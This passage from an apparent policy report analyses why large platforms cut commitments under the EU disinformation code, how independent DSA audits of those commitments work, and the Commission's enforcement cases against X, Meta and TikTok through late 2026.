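Comparing services gives mixed evidence on whether concern about DSA audits led companies to drop measures. Democracy Reporting International regards WhatsApp and Messenger as in principle outside the scope of the DSA, so they were less exposed to its audits, and they dropped only three measures each. But Meta made small cuts across all its services, and Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission had not designated as a very large platform either, made the deepest cut.

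The hate speech code is a better test. It gained the same legal status in January 2025, yet all its large signatories stayed, including X. Agence Europe found it paradoxical that platforms would commit to this code while retreating from the disinformation code. The difference makes sense if what matters to platforms is how far a code goes beyond existing law. The hate speech code largely overlaps with the DSA, so recognition exposed platforms to few new demands. No EU law requires platforms to pay fact-checkers, but a platform that promises to do so under a recognised code must show that the work is being done.

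Several other explanations compete with this one.

American politics, the most obvious explanation for the cuts, was probably not the main one. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, two days before the Commission published the new documents, and Mark Zuckerberg had announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States earlier that month. If the new administration had been the main cause, Meta should have made some of the largest cuts, but it dropped 13% of its measures across its four services, while Microsoft dropped 55%. The signatories had also written the clause on dropping commitments in October 2024, before the American election. That clause shows only that they expected to revise their promises, so the change of government may still have made them bolder when they did. It clearly influenced Meta's reservation, which refers to the January announcement.

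Cost would explain why fact-checking and research fell furthest. Platforms have to keep paying for both, while attending Task-force meetings is cheap. But cost is hard to separate from legal weight, because a vague promise costs almost nothing if nobody checks it and becomes expensive once the company has to do the work, document it and pay for an audit.

New law had made some of the promises less necessary. All four companies dropped Commitment 27, which was to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who want access to sensitive data. The DSA now gives vetted researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, but EDMO's preparatory work for the independent body would still be lost. The reports under the code had also been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for data under the DSA and how many the platforms turned down. Duplication is a good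 explanation for part of the fall in support for researchers, but it cannot explain the largest cut, which was to fact-checking, because no new law replaced the code there.

Lack of relevance, the reason the preamble recognises, is plausible for LinkedIn but much less so for YouTube. Science Feedback found about the same share of false or misleading posts on YouTube as on X. It measured this after the cuts, but nothing suggests that YouTube was free of the problem before them.

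Legal weight was therefore probably one of several causes. It is a documented reason for some of LinkedIn's cuts and a likely one for much of the retreat from fact-checking, which new laws and advertising bans do not explain. The evidence fits the claim that companies are most likely to drop promises that are costly, go beyond their existing duties and are about to be checked. It does not support a general rule that companies abandon promises as soon as these gain legal force.

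### Changes since the conversion

Twitter is still the only large platform known to have left the disinformation code altogether. The code has gained signatories since 2022, even as its largest ones promised less. Most of the new signatories are not platforms. One is QuotaClimat, a French association that monitors how the media cover climate change, which joined on 27 October 2026 at the Commission's invitation.

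As a member of the code, QuotaClimat will attend two plenary meetings a year and take part in working groups on monitoring, elections and the Rapid Response System (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). It calls the code the only way for many campaign groups to deal directly with the large platforms. That gives these groups a reason to stay even if the platforms' promises disappoint them, and their departure would do the platforms little harm.

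Meta has not used its reservation to end fact-checking in the EU. Its March 2026 report still describes a policy against advertisements containing material that fact-checkers have rated false. Elsewhere, it has continued to move away from professional fact-checking. In September 2026 it was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), and its Oversight Board warned that the notes could not replace professional fact-checkers.

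A platform that replaces fact-checking with Community Notes still has to reduce its risks under the DSA. EU DisinfoLab cites figures from the publication Indicator showing that notes reach only 3% of flagged posts on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. EFCSN cites a 2024 study that found no evidence that notes significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets, partly because they appear too slowly. On this evidence, Meta would have difficulty presenting notes as an equal substitute for fact-checking, although its system is still being tested and may improve.

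On 30 July 2026, more than 70,000 people tried to reach Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast, and nearly 100 died. Viral videos had falsely claimed that the border was open or easy to cross. On 11 August the Commission announced a new promise from Meta and TikTok to work more closely with fact-checkers in Europe to prevent another such crisis, as HRT's *Europska komisija* (2026) reported.

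*Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed to set up an "ad-hoc escalation and cooperation mechanism with fact-checkers", prohibit content linked to people smuggling, and block problematic posts or make them less visible. Both companies were holding daily discussions with the Commission and Europol, the EU's police agency.

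Stanciuc finds it ironic that Meta agreed to this after two years of retreating from fact-checking. The agreement shows that the Commission can still obtain such promises quickly when a crisis makes refusal embarrassing. But it is voluntary and covers a single emergency. Unless Meta and TikTok add it to their subscription documents, they can end it without giving the Task-force a reason, and their auditors will have no commitment under the code to check it against.

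## What independent auditors can check

Since July 2025, auditors have had to check platforms' commitments under the disinformation code, and they have a legal right of access to a company's data, systems and staff. Academics and campaign groups can only compare the platforms' reports with public information. Zornetta (2026) counts the audits among the DSA's most significant innovations, because they address the problem of whether platforms' own disclosures are reliable.

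### From the contract to the company's reply

The main rules are in Article 37 of the DSA, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on how auditors must work. An audit goes through seven steps:

1. The platform chooses an auditing firm and pays for the audit. It must first check that the firm is independent and has the right expertise.
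2. The platform and the auditor sign a contract that lists every obligation and commitment the audit will cover. They later attach the contract to the audit report.
3. The platform describes its internal controls and gives the auditor the criteria it uses to judge its own compliance.
4. The auditor designs and carries out its tests. The platform must provide access to documents, databases, test environments and employees, and may not influence the auditor's methods.
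5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and commitment, then gives its overall opinions. It recommends improvements wherever a conclusion is less than fully positive.
6. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" on what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.
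7. The platform publishes the audit report. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it must do so within three months of the audit's completion.

The independence rules bar a firm from auditing a platform if it has advised that platform on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and from giving such advice in the 12 months after the audit. Even a single test of the platform's content moderation system counts as advice. The fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. A firm that audits the company's accounts may also carry out its DSA audit.

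These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, since an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset its client. The accounting firm EY reached negative conclusions about Google's services in 2024, and Google still appointed it again for 2025, which is some evidence that an auditor can criticize a client without losing it. But almost every platform received negative conclusions in the first year, so Google could not easily have found a more lenient firm.

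Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. They start by estimating the risk of a wrong conclusion. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a platform names the sponsor of every political advertisement. The task may be error-prone because thousands of new advertisements arrive each day (inherent risk). The platform's own checks may miss some that don't name a sponsor (control risk), and the auditor's sample may miss them too (detection risk). The higher the first two risks, the more the auditor has to test for itself.

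An auditor's conclusion on an obligation can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied. The auditor may comment on the platform's record-keeping or suggest better controls, for example, but must give a negative conclusion if it thinks the platform broke the obligation.

### Where the code's commitments come in

Auditors check a platform's commitments under a recognised code in the same annual audit as its legal duties under the DSA. They give one opinion on the legal duties and a separate opinion on each code. According to the European Commission, the opinions are separate because the duties are law and the commitments are voluntary. A platform can therefore receive a negative opinion on the disinformation code for breaking a commitment and a positive one on the DSA, or the other way round.

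If a platform has dropped its fact-checking measures, the auditor may still assess under Article 35 whether it is doing enough about false claims, but the finding then forms part of the audit opinion on compliance with the law.

### Google's 94%

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) shows how auditors turn many conclusions into one opinion. EY audited five services (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping) for the year from June 2024 to May 2025. EY found that they had met 331 of their 352 combined obligations (94%), and added comments on 26 of those 331. It reached negative conclusions on the remaining 21 obligations.

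All five services received a negative overall opinion. Under the delegated regulation, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a service negative, however many obligations the service has met.

A service must meet every obligation to avoid a negative opinion, which is hard when there are many. Google's services had about 70 each. If a service had a 99% chance of meeting each obligation, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 49% chance of avoiding a negative opinion (0.99^70). With a 94% chance for each obligation, that would fall to about 1%.

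Google objects that this "binary standard" gives an inaccurate picture of how far each service complies. It argues that a negative conclusion may concern only the way a service documents its compliance, or may result from an isolated event, and that auditors must record a failure even if the company corrected it during the year. Google says it had already corrected 18 of the 21 failures by the time it published its reply.

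Some of the failures were minor. Google Shopping received a negative conclusion because one policy, on product ratings, lacked a short summary. Others were larger than Google suggests. On YouTube, 24 of 33 sets of terms were not available in all 24 official EU languages, though 23 of these lacked only two. The terms for the Google Maps Platform were available in only three languages until late April 2025, almost 11 months into the audit year.

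EY also generally treated a failure as material only if a control had worked for less than 95% of the year or the error rate was above 5%, though it could also count other serious failures. Many small mistakes therefore never led to a negative conclusion.

The best argument for the strict rule is that some legal duties matter more than others, so meeting many easy ones should not make up for a serious breach. Google's 94% gives the same weight to summarising a policy as to reducing risks to elections. A service with 70 obligations that failed only its DSA duty to reduce systemic risks would still score 99%. The rules already partly address Google's complaint about corrected failures, because the auditor must say in its report if a breach lasted for only part of the year.

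The rule makes sense legally, since a company that has broken one duty has not complied with all of them. But when nearly every service receives a negative opinion, readers cannot use it to tell careless companies from careful ones. To do that, they need the conclusions on individual obligations and the reasons behind them.

### Two rounds of audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of DSA audits. KPMG, an accounting firm, carries out these audits itself, including TikTok's in the first round, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its counts come from the published reports, so others can check them.

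| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed. In 2025, auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 19 of the 23 services in KPMG's study. Only Stripchat, a pornographic video service, received a fully positive opinion.

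The improvement is probably real for many routine duties. For the rules on explaining recommender systems, 13% to 25% of conclusions were negative in 2024, depending on the rule, and none were in 2025. But the 2025 round included four services that the 2024 round did not. Some results also got worse. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% for Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision.

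The percentages in the table also leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Such obligations made up almost a fifth of the total for some services. In Zalando's case the auditor said it had too little evidence, while for Facebook and Instagram the main reason was that the Commission was already investigating them.

Auditors treated such investigations differently. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because so many were open. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason, even though X had no negative conclusions. The difference in overall opinions may therefore reflect the auditors' approaches rather than differences between the platforms.

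An auditor has good reasons to withhold a conclusion while a regulator with stronger powers is investigating the same conduct. A positive conclusion might prove wrong within months, and a negative one might seem to prejudge the case. But investigations can last for years, and in the meantime the public gets no independent assessment of the issues that most concern the regulator.

Article 35(1), which requires platforms to reduce their systemic risks, is among the duties closest to the disinformation code. KPMG found that 30% of the 2025 audit conclusions on this article were positive without comments, compared with 79% for all obligations. Another 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. In the remaining cases, about one in six, the auditor reached no conclusion.

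### The hate speech code as a first test

The 2025 round was the first to include a recognised code, the one on illegal hate speech. Seven very large platforms had signed it, but audit results on their commitments were published for only five. The results below come from KPMG's analysis.

| Platform | Result for the hate speech code in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | No overall opinion, because of open investigations |
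| Instagram | No overall opinion, because of open investigations |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive, or positive with comments |
| YouTube | Negative |
| TikTok | Not yet included in the audit |
| X | Included, according to the audit report, but with no conclusions on commitments and no opinion |

Snapchat's auditor had not stated an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred one. Snapchat has two results because KPMG describes that opinion differently in two places.

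Three of the seven platforms received an overall verdict on the code in the first audit. The audited period was also short. For YouTube, EY could examine only the time from 20 January 2025, when the code gained its legal status, to the end of May.

Auditors' conclusions were least favourable on Commitment 2, to review reported hate speech and possibly remove it, which is the commitment that matters most to people who report a post. LinkedIn and YouTube received comments or negative conclusions on it, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram did not reach a conclusion. The code's other commitments cover a platform's terms, its cooperation with other groups, and campaigns to raise awareness. All the conclusions auditors gave on these were positive.

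The conclusions on Commitment 2 for LinkedIn and YouTube were linked to those on Article 16 of the DSA, which contains the general rules on reporting illegal content. An auditor who has already tested how a platform handles such reports can use much of the same evidence for the code. The disinformation code's commitments on fact-checking and media literacy have no close counterpart in the DSA, so auditors can seldom reuse evidence in this way and have to design new tests.

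### The first audits of the disinformation code

In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact, KPMG staff expected every very large platform that had signed the disinformation code to have its first audit under the code in the 2025–2026 cycle. Those reports were due in late 2026. Companies had not yet published all the documents when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the new round on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so it was too early to fully compare how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had done under the code.

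Timing alone limits how useful these audits can be. Google's previous audit year ended on 31 May 2025, so its next one began a month before the code's conversion. If Google kept to the same calendar, its auditor had 11 months of conduct under the code to examine. If Google broke a promise in July 2025, the audit report would make the breach public about 16 months later, long after any election it might have affected.

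The cuts of January 2025 also left the auditors with different tasks. Google's auditor had no fact-checking measures to test for Search and YouTube. Microsoft's auditor had few commitments to test, partly because LinkedIn had dropped several over "auditing challenges". Meta's auditor had the most to test, although open investigations had already kept it from reaching some conclusions in 2025. TikTok's auditor would first have to decide whether the condition attached to the fact-checking commitments was met, because they applied only if it was.

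The rule on overall opinions may give companies a further reason to drop commitments. The results for YouTube and LinkedIn under the hate speech code suggest that auditors form their opinion on the code in the same way as their opinion on the law. If so, one broken commitment is enough for a negative verdict, and Meta has more chances to fail than Microsoft because it has accepted more commitments.

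Readers can correct for this by looking at what a company promised as well as how many promises it kept. If the auditor explained the failures, readers would learn more about Meta's efforts from a negative opinion on Facebook's long list of promises than about Microsoft's from a positive opinion on Bing's short one.

### Keeping a promise and reducing disinformation

The delegated regulation distinguishes between obligations of means, which a platform fulfils by taking the required action, and obligations of results, which it fulfils only by achieving the required outcome. Auditors have to adapt their tests to the kind of obligation. Most commitments in the disinformation code are about means, such as having a policy, offering a tool, funding a partner or publishing a figure.

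Under one measure, Facebook promises to enforce policies against disinformation in advertisements. An auditor can read the policies and check when they were in force. It can draw a sample of advertisements and see whether Facebook's reviewers applied the policies correctly. It can also compare the published number of removals with the company's database. If it finds no serious problems, Facebook has kept its promise. Facebook did not promise that Europeans would see fewer misleading advertisements, so the auditor does not have to check whether they did.

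Checking the figures would be useful in itself, because an auditor could resolve contradictions like those in Meta's national figures. Similarly, the European Commission says auditors should be able to establish whether a transparency report required by the DSA itself was on time, complete, accurate and properly broken down. KPMG found that auditors had discovered mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published reports, and that platforms had sometimes not documented how they calculated their figures.

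The auditors' wording also shows their focus on procedure. The stated purpose of the audit report that X (2025) published is to evaluate the company's "systems and processes" for complying with the DSA. In Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on its app store, Google Play, management first asserts which obligations the service has met and takes responsibility for having a reasonable basis for these assertions. The auditor then examines compliance against management's completed list.

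Auditors can examine compliance in two main ways. An auditor can test the company's controls, for example by checking that a second employee regularly reviews decisions about fake accounts. It can also test the outcome directly by judging a sample of those decisions itself, which is called substantive testing. Controls are quicker to test, but a control that looks good on paper may not catch errors in practice. The delegated regulation requires auditors to do more than examine controls, and for algorithmic systems it also calls for tests, which may include simulations, automated collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

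KPMG found that some audit reports had a table showing how the auditor tested each obligation, while others did not always include this information. No platform's controls over its recommender system were good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone. At Zalando, the auditor did not consider the controls sufficient for any obligation.

Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to take effective measures, so an auditor who examines this duty has to consider whether the measures work. Under the delegated regulation, for example, auditors should assess whether a platform's age checks are effective. Still, Scott and Jahangir say that the risk assessments and audits do not address whether companies are keeping users safe, which is broadly fair for the published documents.

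The audits of Pornhub show that an auditor can reject a company's reasoning on such a point. The site refused to verify users' ages throughout its service, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and could threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and found in both 2025 and 2026 that Pornhub had failed to protect minors. Pornhub did not change its policy, since an auditor can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. A negative conclusion about a promise in the disinformation code would have even less direct force, because it would not concern a legal duty.

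### Eight audits of the same duty

It is hard to know how far two auditors would agree about the same promise, because each platform has one auditor. The next best evidence is a comparison of audits that cover the same duty on different platforms. In *DSA Audits*, published by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, Annabell compared eight first-round audits on Article 26(2). This article requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, as when an influencer is paid to recommend a product, and to make this clear to other users.

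All eight platforms passed, although Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube received comments. The auditors did very different work before passing them.

| Procedure | Audits that used it |
|---|---|
| Asked managers how the platform handles these declarations | 8 |
| Checked that users could reach the tool | 7 |
| Checked that the label was visible on the service | 5 |
| Examined the software code behind the tool | 5 |
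| Tested the relevant IT controls | 5 |
| Read the platform's policy on commercial content | 4 |
| Looked at how a sample of posts used the label | 2 |
| Checked the label's translation into EU languages | 2 |

The only procedure common to all eight audits was talking to the company. Differences between audit firms explain only part of the variation in procedures, because EY carried out five of the audits and its reports varied considerably. EY said it had used samples for Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but did not give their size, although the delegated regulation requires auditors to justify their choice of sample. Only Deloitte's report on LinkedIn gave a sample size, which was one video.

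The auditors also interpreted the duty differently. X has no special tool for declaring advertising and expects users to add a hashtag such as "#ad". FTI accepted this but commented that X relied on user reports to find undeclared advertising. Annabell considers that comment a misreading, because Article 26(2) requires platforms to provide a way to declare advertising but does not require them to catch people who don't. EY's report on Pinterest did not mention the "paid partnership" label, which influencers are supposed to use.

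None of the reports specified how visible or easy to find a label had to be for the platform to pass. The platforms had supplied whatever definitions existed. Snapchat defined "unambiguous" as leaving "no room for multiple interpretations", which is also vague.

Differences in method do not prove that any of the eight conclusions was wrong. A service with one type of post needs fewer tests than one with ten, and the delegated regulation is designed to let auditors choose their methods. However, earlier research by Annabell and her colleagues found that the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were too hard to find or see. The auditors approved all four, two of them without comment. The most likely explanation is that the researchers and auditors applied different standards, and Article 26(2) does not specify which standard is correct.

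A company can use a lenient audit conclusion to justify rejecting the auditor's recommendations. When FTI recommended that X introduce a proper label for commercial posts, X declined, pointing out that FTI had already found it compliant. YouTube also believed that it complied, but agreed to add the missing function to its mobile app.

Article 26(2) imposes a fairly concrete duty. If auditors differ this much over a label on a post, they will probably differ more over a promise in the disinformation code to "continue and strengthen" media literacy work.

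### Who decides what is good enough

The rules on audit criteria favour the platform. Auditors choose their own methods, but the criteria "should be based on" information from the platform about how it monitors its own compliance. Suppose a platform decides that running one campaign a year in each EU country fulfils its promise on media literacy, and the auditor finds that it ran all 27. If the auditor accepts this criterion but considers it weak, the right conclusion under the delegated regulation is "positive with comments". The platform would still pass, although readers would see the auditor's comment that the standard was low.

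The auditor is not completely bound by the platform's view. It must use its professional judgement, question contradictory evidence, and take account of sources such as Commission guidance and other platforms' audits. FTI's audit of Pornhub shows that some auditors do this. But an auditor that fails a platform by a stricter standard must be able to say where that standard comes from.

Auditors mainly answer criticism about vague criteria by saying that the law itself is vague. KPMG notes that Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing risks, drew some of the highest numbers of comments. It attributes this to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the two articles and says further guidance is needed. The Commission's earlier explanatory memorandum, in the Council of the European Union's *Cover Note* (2023), defended a free choice of methods as compatible with rigour and a high level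 of assurance.

KPMG's answer is partly reasonable. An accounting firm has no authority to decide how much fact-checking is enough for a country of five million people, and a company would be right to object if an auditor tried. But vague law does not explain why auditors leave out sample sizes or fail to describe their tests, because they could report both without new guidance.

Guidance can help with the rest, as the protection of minors shows. Article 28 of the DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them, which is as vague as anything in the disinformation code. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that rule out self-declared age as the only age check. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies compare their practices with these guidelines in their 2026 documents. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a standard that the platform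 did not write.

Some measures in the disinformation code are specific enough for an auditor to check without interpreting the wording, such as whether a platform reported every six months or supplied a figure for each member state. To judge whether a platform's policies are "appropriate and tailored", however, the auditor has to start from the platform's own definition unless the Commission or the code's Task-force supplies a better one.

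## Enforcement against platforms inside and outside the code

An auditor can report that a platform broke a promise but cannot punish the platform. The Commission can fine a very large platform, but only on grounds listed in the DSA.

### Which breaches can lead to a fine

Article 74 allows a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and only for some kinds of breach.

| What the company broke | Can the Commission fine it for that alone? | Maximum fine |
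|---|---|---|
| A commitment under the disinformation code | No | None |
| A duty in the DSA, such as keeping a public library of advertisements | Yes | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A commitment made binding under Article 71 | Yes | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Article 71 commitments settle an investigation without a decision on whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaches a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it for the breach. The Commission does not have to prove that the original conduct was illegal, so a binding commitment can be easier to enforce than the legal duty it addresses.

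### The case against X

X's case is the best available test of the consequences of leaving the disinformation code. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records that the DSA's duties for very large platforms began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, and that X had not delivered its first risk assessment by then. On 5 September the Commission asked X about risks to elections and civic discourse, and X delivered the assessment nine days later.

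On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings, its first against any platform under the DSA. They covered five subjects.

| Subject | DSA articles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive design of the blue checkmark | 25(1) | Breach, fined in December 2025 |
| Public library of advertisements | 39 | Breach, fined in December 2025 |
| Researchers' access to public data | 40(12) | Breach, fined in December 2025 |
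| Handling of reports about illegal content | 16(5) and 16(6) | No known decision |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (in the DSA's sense) | 34 and 35(1) | No known decision |

Disinformation comes under the systemic-risk duties. When the Commission opened its case against X, it said it would examine how well X countered information manipulation, and it named Community Notes in particular. X had abandoned its promises on fact-checking, so it was fair to ask whether its own system was good enough. The Commission did not include leaving the code among the suspected breaches.

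In July 2024, less than seven months later, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the checkmark, the advertising library and researchers' access. Such findings set out the Commission's objections so that the company can answer them before any final decision. X answered in September 2024, and the Commission reached its decision more than 14 months later.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. X had let users buy a "verified" status, which once meant that Twitter had checked their identity. Regulators said this could expose users to scams and manipulation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission also found that people could not properly search X's advertising library or rely on it. Researchers who wanted public data faced narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews and a ban on collecting the data automatically.

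X argued on all three subjects that the Commission had not given it enough guidance. It also cited its independent audit to defend its advertising library, but the Commission still found a breach, so a favourable audit does not protect a platform from a fine. X also objected that using platforms' own risk assessments as evidence creates bad incentives. The same could happen with reports under the disinformation code, since a company that expects the Commission to use its report against it has a reason to write less.

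Commissioner Breton announced on 26 May 2023 that X had left the code. The Commission opened proceedings 206 days later and fined X after another 718 days, just over two and a half years after the announcement. The fine is not evidence that leaving the code carries a penalty, because the three duties it enforced also bind signatories. The departure could matter in the systemic-risk part of the case, where the Commission could compare X's measures with the code.

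The *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* from eucrim reports that on 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender systems. It also opened a new case on Grok, the AI tool built into X, over risks that include manipulated sexual images. A summary of the 2023 case that IT-Online published at the time mentions illegal content and recommender systems but not disinformation or Community Notes. The omission may only be a matter of emphasis, because eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that in December 2025 the Commission still described information manipulation as part of the open investigation.

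### What X has to change, and the court challenge

After the fine, X had to submit an action plan for its advertising library and researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to improve the library's search features, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and change its terms so that these researchers are no longer forbidden to collect the data automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes.

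The European Board for Digital Services had called the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026 and clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry it out, so researchers may not benefit fully until January 2027, more than three and a half years after X left the code.

Under Article 75, such a plan can include a commitment to take part in a code of conduct, but none of the measures in the Commission's announcement involves joining one. This is reasonable for breaches concerning a library and a data service, but it means the Commission's first fine has not brought X back to the disinformation code.

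X is also contesting the decision. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court registered three cases on 16 February 2026. Elon Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and two X companies the third.

EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight pleas by X.AI Holdings. In several, the company disputes who is liable, arguing that the Commission wrongly treated it as a provider of X and fined it for a period before it existed. It also argues that the Commission read all three duties too broadly, interpreted the rule on deceptive design in a way that conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech, and ignored how new the alleged offence was when setting the fine. None of the pleas concerns the disinformation code.

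The cases were still pending in late September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to support X. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research have asked to intervene on the Commission's side because X's restrictions had kept researchers from using public data. Peers records that the General Court ruled in October 2026 on Stripchat's 2024 challenge to its designation as a very large platform. At a similar pace, the court would rule on X's fine in about 2028, and the losing side could then appeal.

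### The cases against Meta and TikTok

The Commission investigated Meta and TikTok even though both had stayed in the code. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, four months after it opened proceedings against X. The Meta case covered deceptive advertising and disinformation, the visibility of political posts, and Meta's plan to close CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow elections.

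In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to elections. Romania's constitutional court had just annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a coordinated campaign on the platform. The Commission said it would examine whether people could manipulate TikTok's recommender system, and how TikTok dealt with political advertising and paid political content.

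About a month later, the Commission published the subscription document in which TikTok dropped all 24 of its measures on political and issue advertising. A signatory could thus withdraw its promises on a subject while the Commission was investigating it over that subject.

On 5 December 2025, the day it fined X, the Commission made binding the commitments TikTok had offered on its advertising library. TikTok agreed to show advertisements as users see them, add information on whom advertisers targeted, and improve the search functions. Both platforms had faced objections to their libraries under Article 39. TikTok avoided a fine on that point by settling, and the Commission rejected X's defence.

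TikTok's willingness to settle explains the difference in outcome better than its membership of the code, to which X did not belong. Any company under investigation can seek to settle under Article 71. Signatories have also faced action over researchers' access to data, the third subject of X's fine. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings on this against two of them, Meta and TikTok.

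TikTok's commitments on its advertising library are also much narrower than the promises it dropped. They will help outsiders see who paid for an advertisement, but they do not oblige TikTok to work with fact-checkers or report on the effect of its policies. However, the Commission can fine TikTok directly for breaking them.

The Commission's 2026 findings mostly concerned harms other than disinformation. In February it objected to TikTok's endless supply of new videos, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. The Commission raised similar objections to Instagram and Facebook in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), and in November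 it objected to TikTok's "For You" feed. Its 2026 fine on the online marketplace AliExpress did not concern disinformation either.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings in the Meta case it had opened in April 2024. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it, although the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments.

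These findings show that the Commission can build a case on the general duties to assess and reduce risks. They came more than two and a half years after the proceedings opened and leave the questions about political content and disinformation undecided.

### Whether the Commission has used the code as a benchmark

No published decision up to December 2026 is known to rely on the disinformation code as a benchmark for DSA compliance. The Commission has not yet shown publicly how it would apply that benchmark in a contested case.

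The fine on X was an unlikely first case for the Commission to rely on the disinformation code. It concerned specific duties on design, advertising records and data, so the Commission did not need a code to show what X should have done. Most of the conduct also took place before the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in July 2025. The decision's detailed table of contents has no heading on the code.

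The Commission had a better opportunity to use the code in its findings on Meta's scam advertisements. A fake investment advertisement fits the Commission's definition of disinformation, and Meta's promise under Measure 2.1 covers disinformation in advertisements. The Commission could have used that promise as evidence of what Meta considered appropriate. Its announcement does not mention the code, though the full findings sent to Meta might.

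The Commission is instead considering another code of conduct, on online scams and fraud. It was consulting platforms and the financial sector about the code when the European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed it in November 2026. Signatories could make more concrete promises than those in the disinformation code, because fraud is illegal and banks can help identify it.

Political advertising in Romania would be another suitable test. EU DisinfoLab cites a study by Funky Citizens, a Romanian campaign group, which found 437 advertisements with political content on Romanian Facebook pages after Meta had banned such advertising in the EU. Only 21 of them were labelled as political. Meta still subscribes to the code's measures on labelling, so the Commission could compare these results with what Meta promised.

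### The election guidelines

The Commission also has guidelines for judging how platforms reduce risks to elections, which it published in 2024 under Article 35. A platform may use other measures, but the Commission said it must then prove that they are equally effective. Unlike the code, the guidelines apply to every very large platform, so X cannot leave them and Google cannot opt out of the parts on fact-checking.

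On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision of its election guidelines and gave the public until 23 November to comment. According to its announcement, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the draft proposes measures to deter information manipulation, make recommender systems safer, deal with generative AI and better protect political candidates. It builds on two years of experience with the DSA and the disinformation code. In the announcement, the Commission does not ask platforms to join the code or restore the commitments they have dropped.

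Experience gained under the code may therefore matter more than membership. If the final guidelines adopt a practice that began as a commitment in the code, such as working with fact-checkers before an election, it will become part of a standard that also covers companies outside the code. The guidelines would still not be binding.

The Board expected the Commission to adopt the revision before the end of 2026. EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for it on 2 December, three days after Spain's general election. The Spanish fact-checker Newtral, cited by EU DisinfoLab, found that one in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about that election had spread claims of electoral fraud. France and Poland are among the countries that vote in 2027.

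### Why action on disinformation has been slow

By December 2026, almost three years after opening its case against X, the Commission was not known to have decided any case about disinformation. Critics and supporters of the DSA offer four main explanations.

One problem is a shortage of staff. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them, and argues that resources fall short almost everywhere. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, and both authors want a new enforcement body. Their count shows how complicated the system is, but not how many people the Commission would need to finish the X case.

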